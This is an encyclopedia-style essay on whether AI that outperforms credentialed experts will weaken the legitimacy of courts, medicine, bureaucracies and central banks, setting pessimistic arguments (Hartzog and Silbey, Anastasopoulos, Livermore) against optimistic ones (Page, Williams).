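# Political stability when AI outperforms the credentialed experts whose authority legitimizes institutions

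## Why people obey courts, doctors and officials, and what credentials add

Modern states leave many decisions to people with formal credentials. Judges hold law degrees, doctors hold licences to practise, tax officials have passed an examination or earned the required diploma, and central banks employ trained economists. The public goes along with most of their decisions, usually without checking the reasoning. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the same work, and on some measures does it better. Scholars disagree about how this will affect politics. Some expect courts, hospitals and government departments to lose their standing, and political order to suffer as a result. Others expect better-informed citizens, and still others think a court's authority never depended on its judges knowing more than everybody else. Much of this disagreement goes back to an older one about why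 people obey judges and officials at all.

### Legitimacy, deference and authority

An institution has descriptive legitimacy when people believe it has a right to their obedience, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right, whatever people believe. For example, a driver who pays a parking fine because she thinks the council may levy fines treats the council as legitimate in the descriptive sense. If the council never passed the required by-law, the fine had no normative legitimacy, even though she paid it.

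According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the descriptive concept of legitimacy owes most to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who thought that faith in a social order produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber allowed that people also submit out of calculation, or out of helplessness because they see no acceptable alternative. The fact that people pay taxes and appear in court therefore does not prove that they believe the tax office or the court is legitimate. People might keep obeying an institution for quite a while after they stop believing in it.

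The political theorist David Beetham objected that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, rather than when people believe it is legitimate (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports this objection). Suppose citizens think the most competent available judge should decide their case, and a machine is more competent than the human judge. On Beetham's view, the court has already lost its justification, even if nobody has noticed and everybody still believes in it.

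Deference means accepting a judgment or decision because of who made it, without checking the reasons oneself. A patient defers when she takes the tablets a pharmacist gives her without looking up the trials. People can defer without trusting experts in general. The philosopher Lisa Herzog points out in *Have people really had enough of experts?* (2025) that many people follow the advice of staff at their local hospital whether or not they trust experts in the abstract.

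Philosophers distinguish authority over belief from authority over action (McMyler 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*). A person with epistemic authority is entitled to be believed because she knows more, while a person with practical authority is entitled to be obeyed because she has a right to decide. For example, a doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, and a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to keep to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004).

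A speed limit binds a driver even if she knows the road far better than the legislature does, because her reason to comply comes from the source of the rule and not from its merits. This is practical authority. A doctor's diagnosis carries epistemic authority, which is worth only as much as the doctor's judgement, so a patient has a reason to switch when a better diagnostician turns up. A driver has no similar reason to follow the speed limits of a cleverer parliament in the next country. Philosophers dispute how cleanly the two kinds of authority can be separated. Joseph Raz, for one, tied the right to command to how well people do by following the commands. Most professionals have some of both kinds. A doctor, for example, uses epistemic authority when she gives an opinion on a bad back and practical authority when she signs the sick note.

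In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) distinguished two sources of an institution's legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from governing processes that respond to what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve their problems. Residents of a block of flats might accept a new parking scheme because they elected the committee that drew it up (input), or because they can now find a space (output).

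Both kinds of legitimacy matter to Scharpf because people who share a belief in an institution's legitimacy feel obliged to comply with its decisions, even when those decisions go against their interests and they could easily avoid the penalty. Without such beliefs, Scharpf argued, a liberal government would either fail to govern or turn into a police state. An institution needs more legitimacy when it asks more of people, so a prison sentence requires far more justification than a rule on the size of envelopes. Scharpf also doubted that a surplus of one kind of legitimacy could fully make up for a shortage of the other, so excellent results would not simply replace elections.

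### Weber's trained official

Weber sorted claims to obedience into three pure types. People may obey because a custom is old and sacred, because a leader seems extraordinary, or because they accept a body of rules and the right of certain people to issue commands under it. Weber called the last type legal authority and found it mainly in the modern state. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal order of rules, and to an official only within the limits of the office. A tax inspector, for example, can demand a shopkeeper's accounts but has no say in whom the shopkeeper marries.

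Weber then described the staff that suits this kind of rule. Superiors, not voters, choose officials for their technical qualifications, which in the most rational case are proven by an examination or a diploma. Officials work full time for a salary, make a career of the job and keep the office's property separate from their own. Lower offices answer to higher ones, so the public can complain to a higher office. Officials treat everyone in the same situation alike, without affection or anger. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, adds neutrality towards politicians as well as towards the public.

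The people who apply rules need training because applying them fully rationally takes specialised knowledge. Weber described bureaucratic administration as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Officials know their field from training and know the cases from their own files, which outsiders never see. Weber thought this knowledge gave them so much power that a permanent official usually gets his way in the long run over a minister who is not a specialist.

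Weber's account makes two separate claims. Rules give officials the right to command, while knowledge explains why administration by trained officials works better than its rivals and why a modern society can hardly do without it. Until someone finds out, an inspector who cheated in the entrance examination can still send out tax demands that people must pay. For Weber, rules and knowledge went together in practice because there was no other source of competence. He wrote that the only choice in administration lay between bureaucracy and dilettantism. A capable machine is a third option, which Weber had no reason to consider. It need not disturb obedience much if people obey mainly because of the rules, but it could cause serious trouble if they obey because of officials' superior knowledge.

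### What a credential does

A credential is a degree, licence or examination result that certifies competence and often gives its holder the legal right to practise a profession or make official decisions.

Credentials such as diplomas are a relatively easy-to-read signal of skill for people who cannot judge it themselves. A patient cannot test a surgeon before the operation and may not be able to tell afterwards whether a bad result was bad luck. Citizens have a similar problem with public power. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they can seldom verify how much influence they have on political decisions, so descriptive legitimacy depends largely on trust, which relies on signals.

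Credentials also keep competitors out. In a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, Weber attributed the demand for examinations to "a desire to limit the supply of candidates" and to reserve posts for diploma holders. He argued that education had replaced noble ancestry as the qualification for office.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, made the most thorough case of this kind. In *The Material Basis of Jurisprudence* (1993), he called the legal profession a cartel, a group of sellers who restrict competition among themselves and from outside, and compared it to a medieval guild. In his imaginary example, linen weavers give the duke their best cloth every year, and in return the duke bans everyone else's linen from the duchy, under a charter that justifies the ban as protecting the public. In the modern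 profession, years of compulsory schooling and a hard written exam serve the same purpose as the charter. They also need government backing, without which private restrictions rarely last. Posner granted that the lawyers' cartel had some good effects. He suspected that its net effect was bad, but admitted that he could not prove it.

Posner's lecture *Professionalisms* (1998) moved from the market to the knowledge itself. It argued that an occupation is a profession because people believe its members have special knowledge, whether or not they do. Medicine, for example, was highly prestigious in medieval Italy, when physicians could cure almost nothing. Posner called the gap between belief and knowledge "professional mystique". On this account, professions maintain it by writing obscurely, demanding long schooling, playing down their interest in money and trying to outlaw rival services whose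 success would embarrass them. They also resist attempts to set their knowledge down in a form that outsiders could use. Posner could already imagine computerised diagnosis eroding the position of doctors, and artificial intelligence that of lawyers.

Posner thought that professional standing was only partly mystique. Medicine had shed much of its mystique since the 1960s as its treatments improved, while law lagged behind. But he argued that people can do without even professionals who have real knowledge once they can use that knowledge without going through the training.

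AI that outperforms doctors weakens a medical licence as a signal of expertise well before it affects the legal monopoly that the licence grants. The licence still certifies that a doctor finished her training, but patients can no longer rely on it to find the best judgement available. The law that reserves prescriptions to doctors stays in force until a legislature changes it, so a patient who believes a chatbot and not the doctor still needs the doctor's signature.

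### Four institutions compared

Credentials matter more in some institutions than in others. Arrangements differ between countries, and the table gives only the common pattern.

| | What the credential certifies | Who appoints | Who can appeal | What else supports obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Legal training, usually a law degree and a professional examination | Government or a judicial commission; voters in some American states | The losing party, to a higher court | State force, a hearing, published reasons |
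| Doctors | Medical training and supervised practice, plus a state licence | Hospitals hire them; patients often choose them | The patient, who can refuse, seek a second opinion, complain or sue | Consent, personal care, a duty to the patient |
| Civil servants | General or technical competence, by examination or diploma | Superiors, under rules that the legislature sets | The person affected, to a higher office and often to a court | Legality, equal treatment, a link to elected government |
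| Central banks and similar policy bodies | Usually advanced study in economics or another technical field; seldom a licence | Government, often with the legislature's approval | Hardly anyone, on a single interest-rate decision; legislators can change the mandate | A legal mandate, distance from party politics, results |

Judges and civil servants have the most support for their authority besides their expertise. German constitutional law, Engel explains, ties officials to voters by letting them exercise public power only if their appointment traces back, through the government, to a decision of Parliament. Doctors have no such tie to voters. Apart from a few powers such as signing certificates, their authority rests on what they know, so a machine that diagnoses better competes with them directly.

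Central banks are unusual because their governors need no licence and the law deliberately shields them from voters. They therefore rely on output legitimacy, which comes from producing good results. In most democracies, elected politicians still have final authority over them. Scharpf notes that ordinary legislation can reverse a national central bank's decisions or end its independence if the bank remains in conflict with what majorities want. The European Central Bank is better insulated because its mandate is set by treaty.

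People's willingness to defer to experts also depends on the kind of question. Reiner Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, separates specialists, who apply known rules to familiar problems, from advisors, who help a client choose when facts are uncertain or values conflict. People readily accept a specialist's rule-following, which Grundmann sees as the basis of health care, public administration and legitimate technocracy. They are more likely to resist advice on a contested choice, because technical skill cannot settle which goal to prefer. A central bank acts much like a specialist when it applies a formula, but not when it weighs unemployment against inflation, and it is less obvious what it would mean for a machine to do that better.

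### The argument in five steps

The worry that AI will unsettle politics by outperforming credentialed experts is a chain of claims:

1. AI does the professionals' work better on a measure that matters. For an X-ray the measure may be simple accuracy. For a criminal sentence people will disagree about the measure itself.
2. The public comes to believe it. Belief can lag behind the facts or run ahead of them, as it did for Posner's medieval physicians.
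3. People stop deferring to the credentialed. They might not, if they still want a human to decide, or if the professional keeps their trust by using the AI herself.
4. The lost deference spreads from the professionals to the institution, and compliance falls. This is the jump from epistemic to practical authority: people who doubt the judge's skill also begin to ignore the court's orders.
5. Politics becomes unstable, through mass non-compliance, violent conflict or irregular changes of power.

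Each step can happen without the next one. Someone could accept step 1, give every later step a 70 per cent chance once the one before it has happened, and put the whole chain at only about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70 per cent is made up, but it shows why a strong case for the early steps is not yet a case for the last. Governments can also act between steps 4 and 5. They can enforce harder, with the consequences Scharpf feared, or reform the institution, or let a machine decide and tell the public so.

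Scharpf (2009) argues in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity* that shared belief in legitimacy secures voluntary compliance with decisions people did not want, including the consent of those who lost. If so, a loss of deference should show first among losing litigants, refused applicants and taxpayers with large bills, because people who get what they asked for have little reason to question who decided it.

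Instability can also start with professionals and the students training to join them, whatever the public thinks of experts. Young doctors and lawyers have spent years earning credentials in the expectation of income, rank and a secure post. If AI makes their skills common, those credentials lose much of their value. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Professional Input* that experts who correct and refine an AI system's output hand over know-how they had never written down, and so may speed up the automation of their own work.

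People who lose status in this way are educated and used to being listened to, and some of them run the state. They could organise against the government or, if they are still in post, do their jobs without conviction. Weber gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. He thought that a ruler who feels sure enough of his subjects can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards them, but that why his own staff obey him still matters a great deal.

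## The case that institutions will lose their authority

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, share Weber's concern with the people inside institutions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they say AI changes how these people learn, argue and decide, and that the institutions then lose both their ability to adapt and their legitimacy. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They told Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, that the cause is mostly AI that works as intended, so stopping misuse would not help much.

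### What AI does to an institution

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, law or higher education. A hospital, in their terms, is an organisation that puts the norms of medicine into practice. The expectation that senior doctors will explain their diagnoses to trainees on ward rounds is part of medicine and would remain if any one hospital closed. Institutions have a purpose, a hierarchy of roles, people with expertise, and enough independence to correct themselves. They last only while people inside and outside them believe in their mission and competence, and everyday dealings between people sustain that belief.

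Hartzog and Silbey think AI erodes expertise because institutions short of money will let software do any job it does well enough. When one tax examiner takes over from another, she picks up know-how that nobody has written down and adapts it to new circumstances. When software takes over, nobody picks up that know-how, and the remaining examiners get less practice, so their skills fade. Hartzog and Silbey think the institution suffers even when the AI is right, because its staff become less skilled and less valued. When the AI is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the errors before they spread.

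AI also removes opportunities to object to a decision. Suppose an insurer's software chooses which medical bills to pay. A patient learns that she owes more, but not why, and neither she nor the insurer's clerks can challenge the rule because it is inside the software. Software also has no conscience and no career to risk. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error.

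Finally, AI isolates people. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague gets less practice at disagreeing with colleagues and trusting them. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that makes more work for the recipient. Of these, 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy afterwards. That figure covers only bad output, though, and colleagues may not mind good output.

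In Hartzog and Silbey's most telling example, the government sends you a bill for $100,000 in back taxes and threatens to put a lien on your home. When you contest it, officials say their new AI system found the debt. They don't know exactly how, but they assume the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. Hartzog and Silbey call this an arbitrary use of power, even if you owe the money.

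Something close to this has already happened. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a lawsuit over a state agency's automated system. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, had missed the errors the other side found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court barred the agency from using it. Calo and Citron see a threat to agencies in general, because the standard defence of giving power to unelected officials is that a complicated world needs more expertise than a legislature has. Officials who cannot explain their own decisions lose that defence. But the people who sued did get a remedy from another institution, the court.

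### Automated majoritarianism

Jason Anastasopoulos, who teaches public administration at the University of Georgia, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* (2025) that democratic administration depends on officials who consider each person's case and give reasons. Automated systems instead apply statistical patterns. In Gultasli's interview, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, he calls the result "automated majoritarianism", meaning that the system works well for most people and badly for minorities and others in unusual circumstances.

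A hypothetical benefits office shows how this could happen. It receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 9,000 are typical and 1,000 are unusual, for example because the applicant has a rare illness or a patchy work record. Officials get 10 per cent of the typical cases and 20 per cent of the unusual ones wrong. The AI gets 2 per cent of the typical cases and 40 per cent of the unusual ones wrong.

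| Who decides | Errors in 9,000 typical cases | Errors in 1,000 unusual cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| AI | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| AI for typical cases, officials for unusual ones | 180 | 200 | 380 |

The office can truthfully announce that AI has cut its errors by almost half, even though an unusual applicant's chance of a wrong decision has doubled. Unusual applicants' share of the office's errors has risen from 18 per cent to 69 per cent. Those with no connection to each other may blame bad luck, but those who share a neighbourhood, a language or a patients' group will compare experiences and conclude that the office works for everybody but them.

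This argument depends on the AI being worse than officials at unusual cases. Anastasopoulos thinks any prediction system handles the average case well and edge cases badly. This is plausible for a score that combines a fixed list of factors, such as COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as risky far more often than white ones. But a system that can read the whole file, including a specialist's letter about a rare illness, might do better than a clerk unfamiliar with the disease. If the AI got only 15 per cent of the unusual cases wrong, it would beat the officials on both ordinary and unusual cases, and the complaint about unequal errors would be much weaker. An agency would need to measure errors on its own unusual cases separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show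 them.

Anastasopoulos recommends what he calls a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials who keep control of decisions about rights and fairness. The last row of the table, a simplified version of this model, has the fewest errors, but it assumes that somebody can tell in advance which cases are unusual. Anastasopoulos doubts that governments under pressure to cut costs will pay for the centaur model. He adds that AI may bring highly skilled workers into populist politics, which would threaten stability in another way.

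### Where the next experts come from

A professional licence is supposed to certify judgement, which people acquire largely by doing junior work. New lawyers research points of law and review contracts, and senior lawyers correct them. If AI does this work, fewer people get the practice.

Suppose a law firm takes on 30 trainees a year, and six of them can run a difficult case alone ten years later. If the firm hires ten trainees instead, it can expect two such lawyers. For most of that decade it will notice only the savings, because lawyers who trained under the old system are still there to check the work. The firm and its rivals may also each hope to hire people the others have trained.

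In *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, Runyon (2026) reports that technologists, academics and law firm leaders have separately come to fear something like this. (Runyon writes for an institute run by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers.) But Lorie Almon, who chairs the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, concedes in the same article that nobody has proved which parts of legal apprenticeship produce good judgement. Lawyers learned by doing tedious junior tasks, and some turned out well. Firms are therefore removing parts of a training system without knowing which ones mattered.

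The best experiment in law came out the other way. Four professors at the University of Minnesota randomly divided about 100 law students into a group that used AI from the outset and a group that used it only at the end, as Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

1. Students wrote a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and the other worked alone.
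2. Everybody answered six multiple-choice questions without notes or AI.
3. Everybody applied the rule to a client's problem, without AI but with their own first memo to hand.
4. Everybody revised that second memo with AI.

The students who used AI on the first memo did 50 to 70 per cent better on it. Their understanding of the law was no worse afterwards, although the professors had predicted it would be, and they also did better on the third task, when nobody had AI. In the last task, AI tended to improve weak memos and sometimes made strong ones worse.

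This is only modest evidence against deskilling, the loss of skill from leaving a task to a machine. Students could consult their first memo during the third task, so the AI group may have reasoned better or may just have had better notes. The tasks also took under three hours in total, and the professors warn that skills could fade with longer use.

For practising professionals, the main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent)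 before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after.

If the fall reflects lost skill, it is a large one for a screening test. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several serious weaknesses in the study. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at looking.

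It is also puzzling that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than before they had it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 9 to 14 percentage points. Either the Polish doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the study cannot establish which explanation is right. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs testing.

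Experiments elsewhere have found effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, though no experiment has yet established this. In one trial summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), high-school pupils with unrestricted AI did better on practice problems than pupils who never had it, but worse when they later worked alone. A tutoring version that guided pupils through the work largely avoided this harm. Law firms and hospitals could probably avoid it too, if someone paid for junior staff to do work themselves that software could do much faster.

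### Deciding worse and being believed less

Hartzog and Silbey predict that institutions will become "ossified and delegitimized", as though one caused the other. But public confidence in an institution can hold steady while its decisions get worse, or fall while they improve.

If the colonoscopy finding is right, patients are getting worse care whenever the AI is off, but no patient can see that her doctor now finds adenomas in 22 people out of 100 instead of 28. Trust in the hospital might not change. The benefits office in the table, by contrast, decides better overall but still loses the confidence of one group. In the case Calo and Citron describe, bad decisions coincided with lost confidence, but only after a lawsuit had made the errors public.

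Studies of skill and error can show that institutions make worse decisions, but only surveys and experiments on the public can show that people believe them less. Hartzog and Silbey offer little survey or experimental evidence about government offices or courts. Even a clear fall in trust would be hard to attribute to AI. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in April 2026, points out that polls had shown trust in institutions falling for years, and that staff had stopped respecting institutional roles well before AI arrived. In 2020, for example, New York Times reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion pages, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun.

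### If the AI is better than the staff

In January 2026, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey's article by asking what they were comparing AI with. According to his abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to compare it with institutions as they ought to work. They do admit that real institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". But a person who cannot afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect AI help and no help.

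Part of their case also assumes that the AI is unreliable. They say that AI will inevitably "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence, and that its predictions fail when the world changes because it can only look backwards. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, admired the article but wrote in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its argument applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. Both objections get weaker as the systems improve. They were never decisive, since human clerks also make mistakes and struggle with unfamiliar situations.

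Lost skill is also less of a worry if the AI is more accurate than the staff it replaces. Few people mind, for example, that accountants no longer add up long columns by hand. But lost skill still matters, because hospitals and courts usually promise that a qualified person has checked the AI's work. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas by herself is poorly placed to notice when the AI has missed one, so the hospital would be promising a safeguard it no longer had.

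Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether the output of an AI that copied human legal reasoning perfectly should count as law in the full sense. More accurate predictions would not persuade anyone who thinks a convicted person is owed judgement by a fellow human being. This is an argument about normative legitimacy, and it leaves open whether defendants would feel the same way.

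Better AI could make it harder for public offices to handle appeals and complaints. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, point out that offices cope partly because writing these submissions takes effort. After the 2020 American election, activists swamped local election offices with records requests, and staff had to drop election work to deal with them. With AI, one person can produce thousands of plausible submissions with almost no effort, and an office that must by law consider them all will fall behind. The office can use AI to sort them, but then the sorting system determines who gets heard.

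Of the pessimists' arguments, the one that depends least on AI performing badly comes from Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025). Livermore argues that liberal democracies rely on friction to make it harder for governments to abuse their power. Officials raise objections, judges block orders and caseworkers stall on instructions they think are wrong. An algorithm carries out its orders without such resistance. As it improves, keeping the people who might have refused becomes harder to justify, and clerks who only approve its decisions don't provide the same check.

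Livermore does not oppose every use of AI. Albania has announced that an AI system will choose the winners of its public contracts, and he thinks this may be defensible in a country with a corruption problem. He still sees a drawback, because local officials also use contracts to build alliances that can challenge the people in power.

Livermore's argument holds even if AI is accurate. It implies that a government will be able to get its way more easily than before, with fewer people in a position to refuse. The government could lose its right to be obeyed even as people obeyed it more, so the argument does not imply that people will stop obeying. Citizens might notice the loss only when the government gave an order that its officials would once have refused to carry out.

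## Two cases for optimism: better-informed laypeople and a return to expert consensus

Lionel Page, an economist, and Dan Williams, a philosopher, are hopeful about AI's effect on the public, while Hartzog and Silbey worry about its effect on the people who work inside institutions. Page thinks experts will lose power because AI will let laypeople check what they say. Williams thinks chatbots will make expert opinion more powerful by passing it on to people who would never have listened to an expert. Both could be partly right, since Page is mostly talking about experts as people and Williams about what experts believe.

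### Page on the market power of experts

A firm has market power when it can partly escape competition, for example because customers cannot easily compare its products with other firms'. A garage can overcharge a driver who doesn't know what a new clutch costs. Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that experts have a similar "intellectual market power". They gain attention, status and influence partly because their audience cannot tell how good their claims are.

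Page's main example is the French scientist Didier Raoult. In March 2020 Donald Trump suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and some autoimmune diseases, could be a "game changer" against COVID-19. Much of the interest in the drug came from Raoult, who said with complete confidence that it worked. His evidence was poor. The first study did not assign treatment at random, and its final analysis left out several treated patients who had done badly. The second covered 80 treated patients but had no control group to show how they would have done without the drug. The journal eventually retracted the first paper. Raoult still appealed to his rank, answering a challenge in a television debate in June 2026 with "I'm not you; I'm a doctor and a scientist."

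A made-up example helps explain why people accept experts' claims without checking them. Suppose a famous doctor recommends a £100 course of tablets, and you think there is a one in five chance that the tablets are useless. A reliable check would save you £100 one time in five, so it is worth £20 on average. Finding and reading the trials would take you a weekend, which you value at much more than £20, so you take the doctor's word. If a chatbot can do the same check in five minutes, it becomes worth doing.

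Suppose a doctor makes an exaggerated claim to 1,000 people. Each person who believes it adds one point to the doctor's reputation, and each person who checks it and sees through it takes away three. If ten people check, the doctor gains 990 points and loses 30, so exaggerating helps the doctor's reputation. If 250 people check, the gain and the loss are both 750. If more than 250 check, the doctor does better by sticking to the evidence, and even people who never check get more honest advice.

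Easier checking would not end exaggeration altogether, though. Once only one claim in a hundred is useless, a check saves you £1 on average, so you may not spend even five minutes on it. If enough people stop checking, exaggerating becomes worthwhile again.

Page tried this by asking ChatGPT, as a layperson might, whether to take hydroxychloroquine for COVID, and got a clear answer in plain English. But Page asked in 2026, long after other researchers had tested the drug properly. In March 2020 a chatbot could have given good reason for doubt by pointing out the weaknesses in Raoult's method, but it could not have reported the results of unfinished trials.

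It is also unclear how much a chatbot adds to a search engine. Page's follow-up, *AI and democracy* (2026), cites an experiment in which about 3,000 people researched political questions. Those who used AI got better at telling true information from false, but only by about as much as those who did an ordinary internet search. Search engines were widely available in 2020, and Raoult still became world-famous. Page's argument therefore works only if AI is easier to use than a search engine, so that more people check claims, or if it is better at explaining technical papers than it is at political facts. Both seem plausible to me, but the experiment does not establish either.

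Page accepts that chatbots lean left on political questions, partly because educated professionals wrote so much of their training text. The makeup of that text also limits Page's argument outside politics. A chatbot is well placed to catch an expert who departs from the rest of the profession, as Raoult did. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that the whole profession shares, since the profession wrote most of what the chatbot learned on the subject. Easy checking therefore threatens the market power of individual experts much more than that of their profession.

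### Williams and Matthews on convergence

Williams (2025) argues in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* that social media mainly removed the gatekeepers of the old media, which brought into the open beliefs that many people already held. Williams plays down the popular story that algorithms manipulate the public into populism.

In the March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, Williams argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, move influence back towards people with expert knowledge. Williams calls them "a technocratising force" in a passage that Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

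One reason AI might return people to expert consensus is its training. According to the climate website Skeptical Science, chatbots generally give mainstream answers, and you have to try quite hard to get one to cast doubt on climate change. Another reason is that AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level help, so a product that spreads falsehoods is bad for business and may lead to lawsuits.

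Williams also thinks chatbots are better than human experts at communicating expert opinion. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams argues that a chatbot can answer each person's particular doubts without losing patience or making them feel looked down on. A mother who worries about vaccines can ask it twenty questions in a row, and few doctors have time to answer that many.

The best-known experiment on this point is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is impressive because many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs, so evidence would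 not change them. But most participants still believed their theory to some degree.

Williams builds on a distinction that the journalist Dylan Matthews draws in *Pro-social media* between diverging media, which make people's pictures of the world less alike, and converging media, which make them more alike. The printing press was diverging, because it let Protestants spread their ideas widely and let scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources.

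Matthews groups chatbots with network television because they give nearly everybody the same answer to the same question. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of Musk's conservative followers. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

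People can converge on views that are wrong. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against racial segregation. According to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), the network era fostered wide trust in mainstream institutions but also helped the American government wage a war based on lies. Williams concedes, according to Hvylya, that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of opinion.

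### The Financial Times simulation

The most widely discussed data for this view appeared in a Financial Times article by John Burn-Murdoch on 28 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the article drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions.

According to James Rosen-Birch, a technologist who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch used language models to play the part of chatbot users, and no voters took part. Half of the simulated users had opinions taken from survey data, and half had none. They discussed politics with the main chatbots, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's original position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's reply (20 per cent).

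*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes results showing that Grok moved users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. All four moved people away from the extremes. The chatbots also almost never agreed with claims that elections are rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

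Unfortunately, the averaging alone produces much of this convergence. The table applies the 80/20 formula to three imaginary users on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

| User's original position | After a chatbot that answers 4 to everyone | After a chatbot that answers 10 to everyone | After a chatbot that agrees with each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6 | 5 |
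| 10 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap between the extremes | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Any chatbot that gives everybody the same answer narrows the gap between their views by 20 per cent, even if the answer is far-right propaganda. That figure is also an assumption. Rosen-Birch traces it to a study in Science of chatbots whose task was to persuade people, which is not the task of most chatbots.

Burn-Murdoch did find where the chatbots' answers lay on the political scale, and that they did not simply agree with users who held strong opinions. If they had, there would have been no movement to report, as in the last column. This is useful evidence for Williams about chatbots' answers, but not about how people respond to them. The label "extreme" may also mislead. From Arse to Elbow reports, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey questions accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans,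 so the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position.

### What each view predicts

Applied to doctors, courts and government agencies, the two arguments have different implications.

| | If Page is right | If Williams is right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Patients stick with doctors whose advice survives a check and leave those who bluff. | More patients accept mainstream medicine, including some who distrust their own doctor. |
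| Courts | Losing parties can test a judge's reasons, so weak rulings attract more criticism and appeals. | More people see a ruling as most lawyers see it, and fewer believe that the court is corrupt. |
| Agencies | Officials have to defend their figures against well-informed objections. | Official findings on food safety or climate reach, and convince, people who never read them. |

In Page's scenario, average trust in doctors could rise or fall, depending on how good doctors turn out to be when patients check. The clearer sign would be careful doctors gaining trust and careless ones losing it. In Williams's scenario, the sign would be growing agreement with the expert consensus on questions such as vaccine safety, especially among people who used to reject it.

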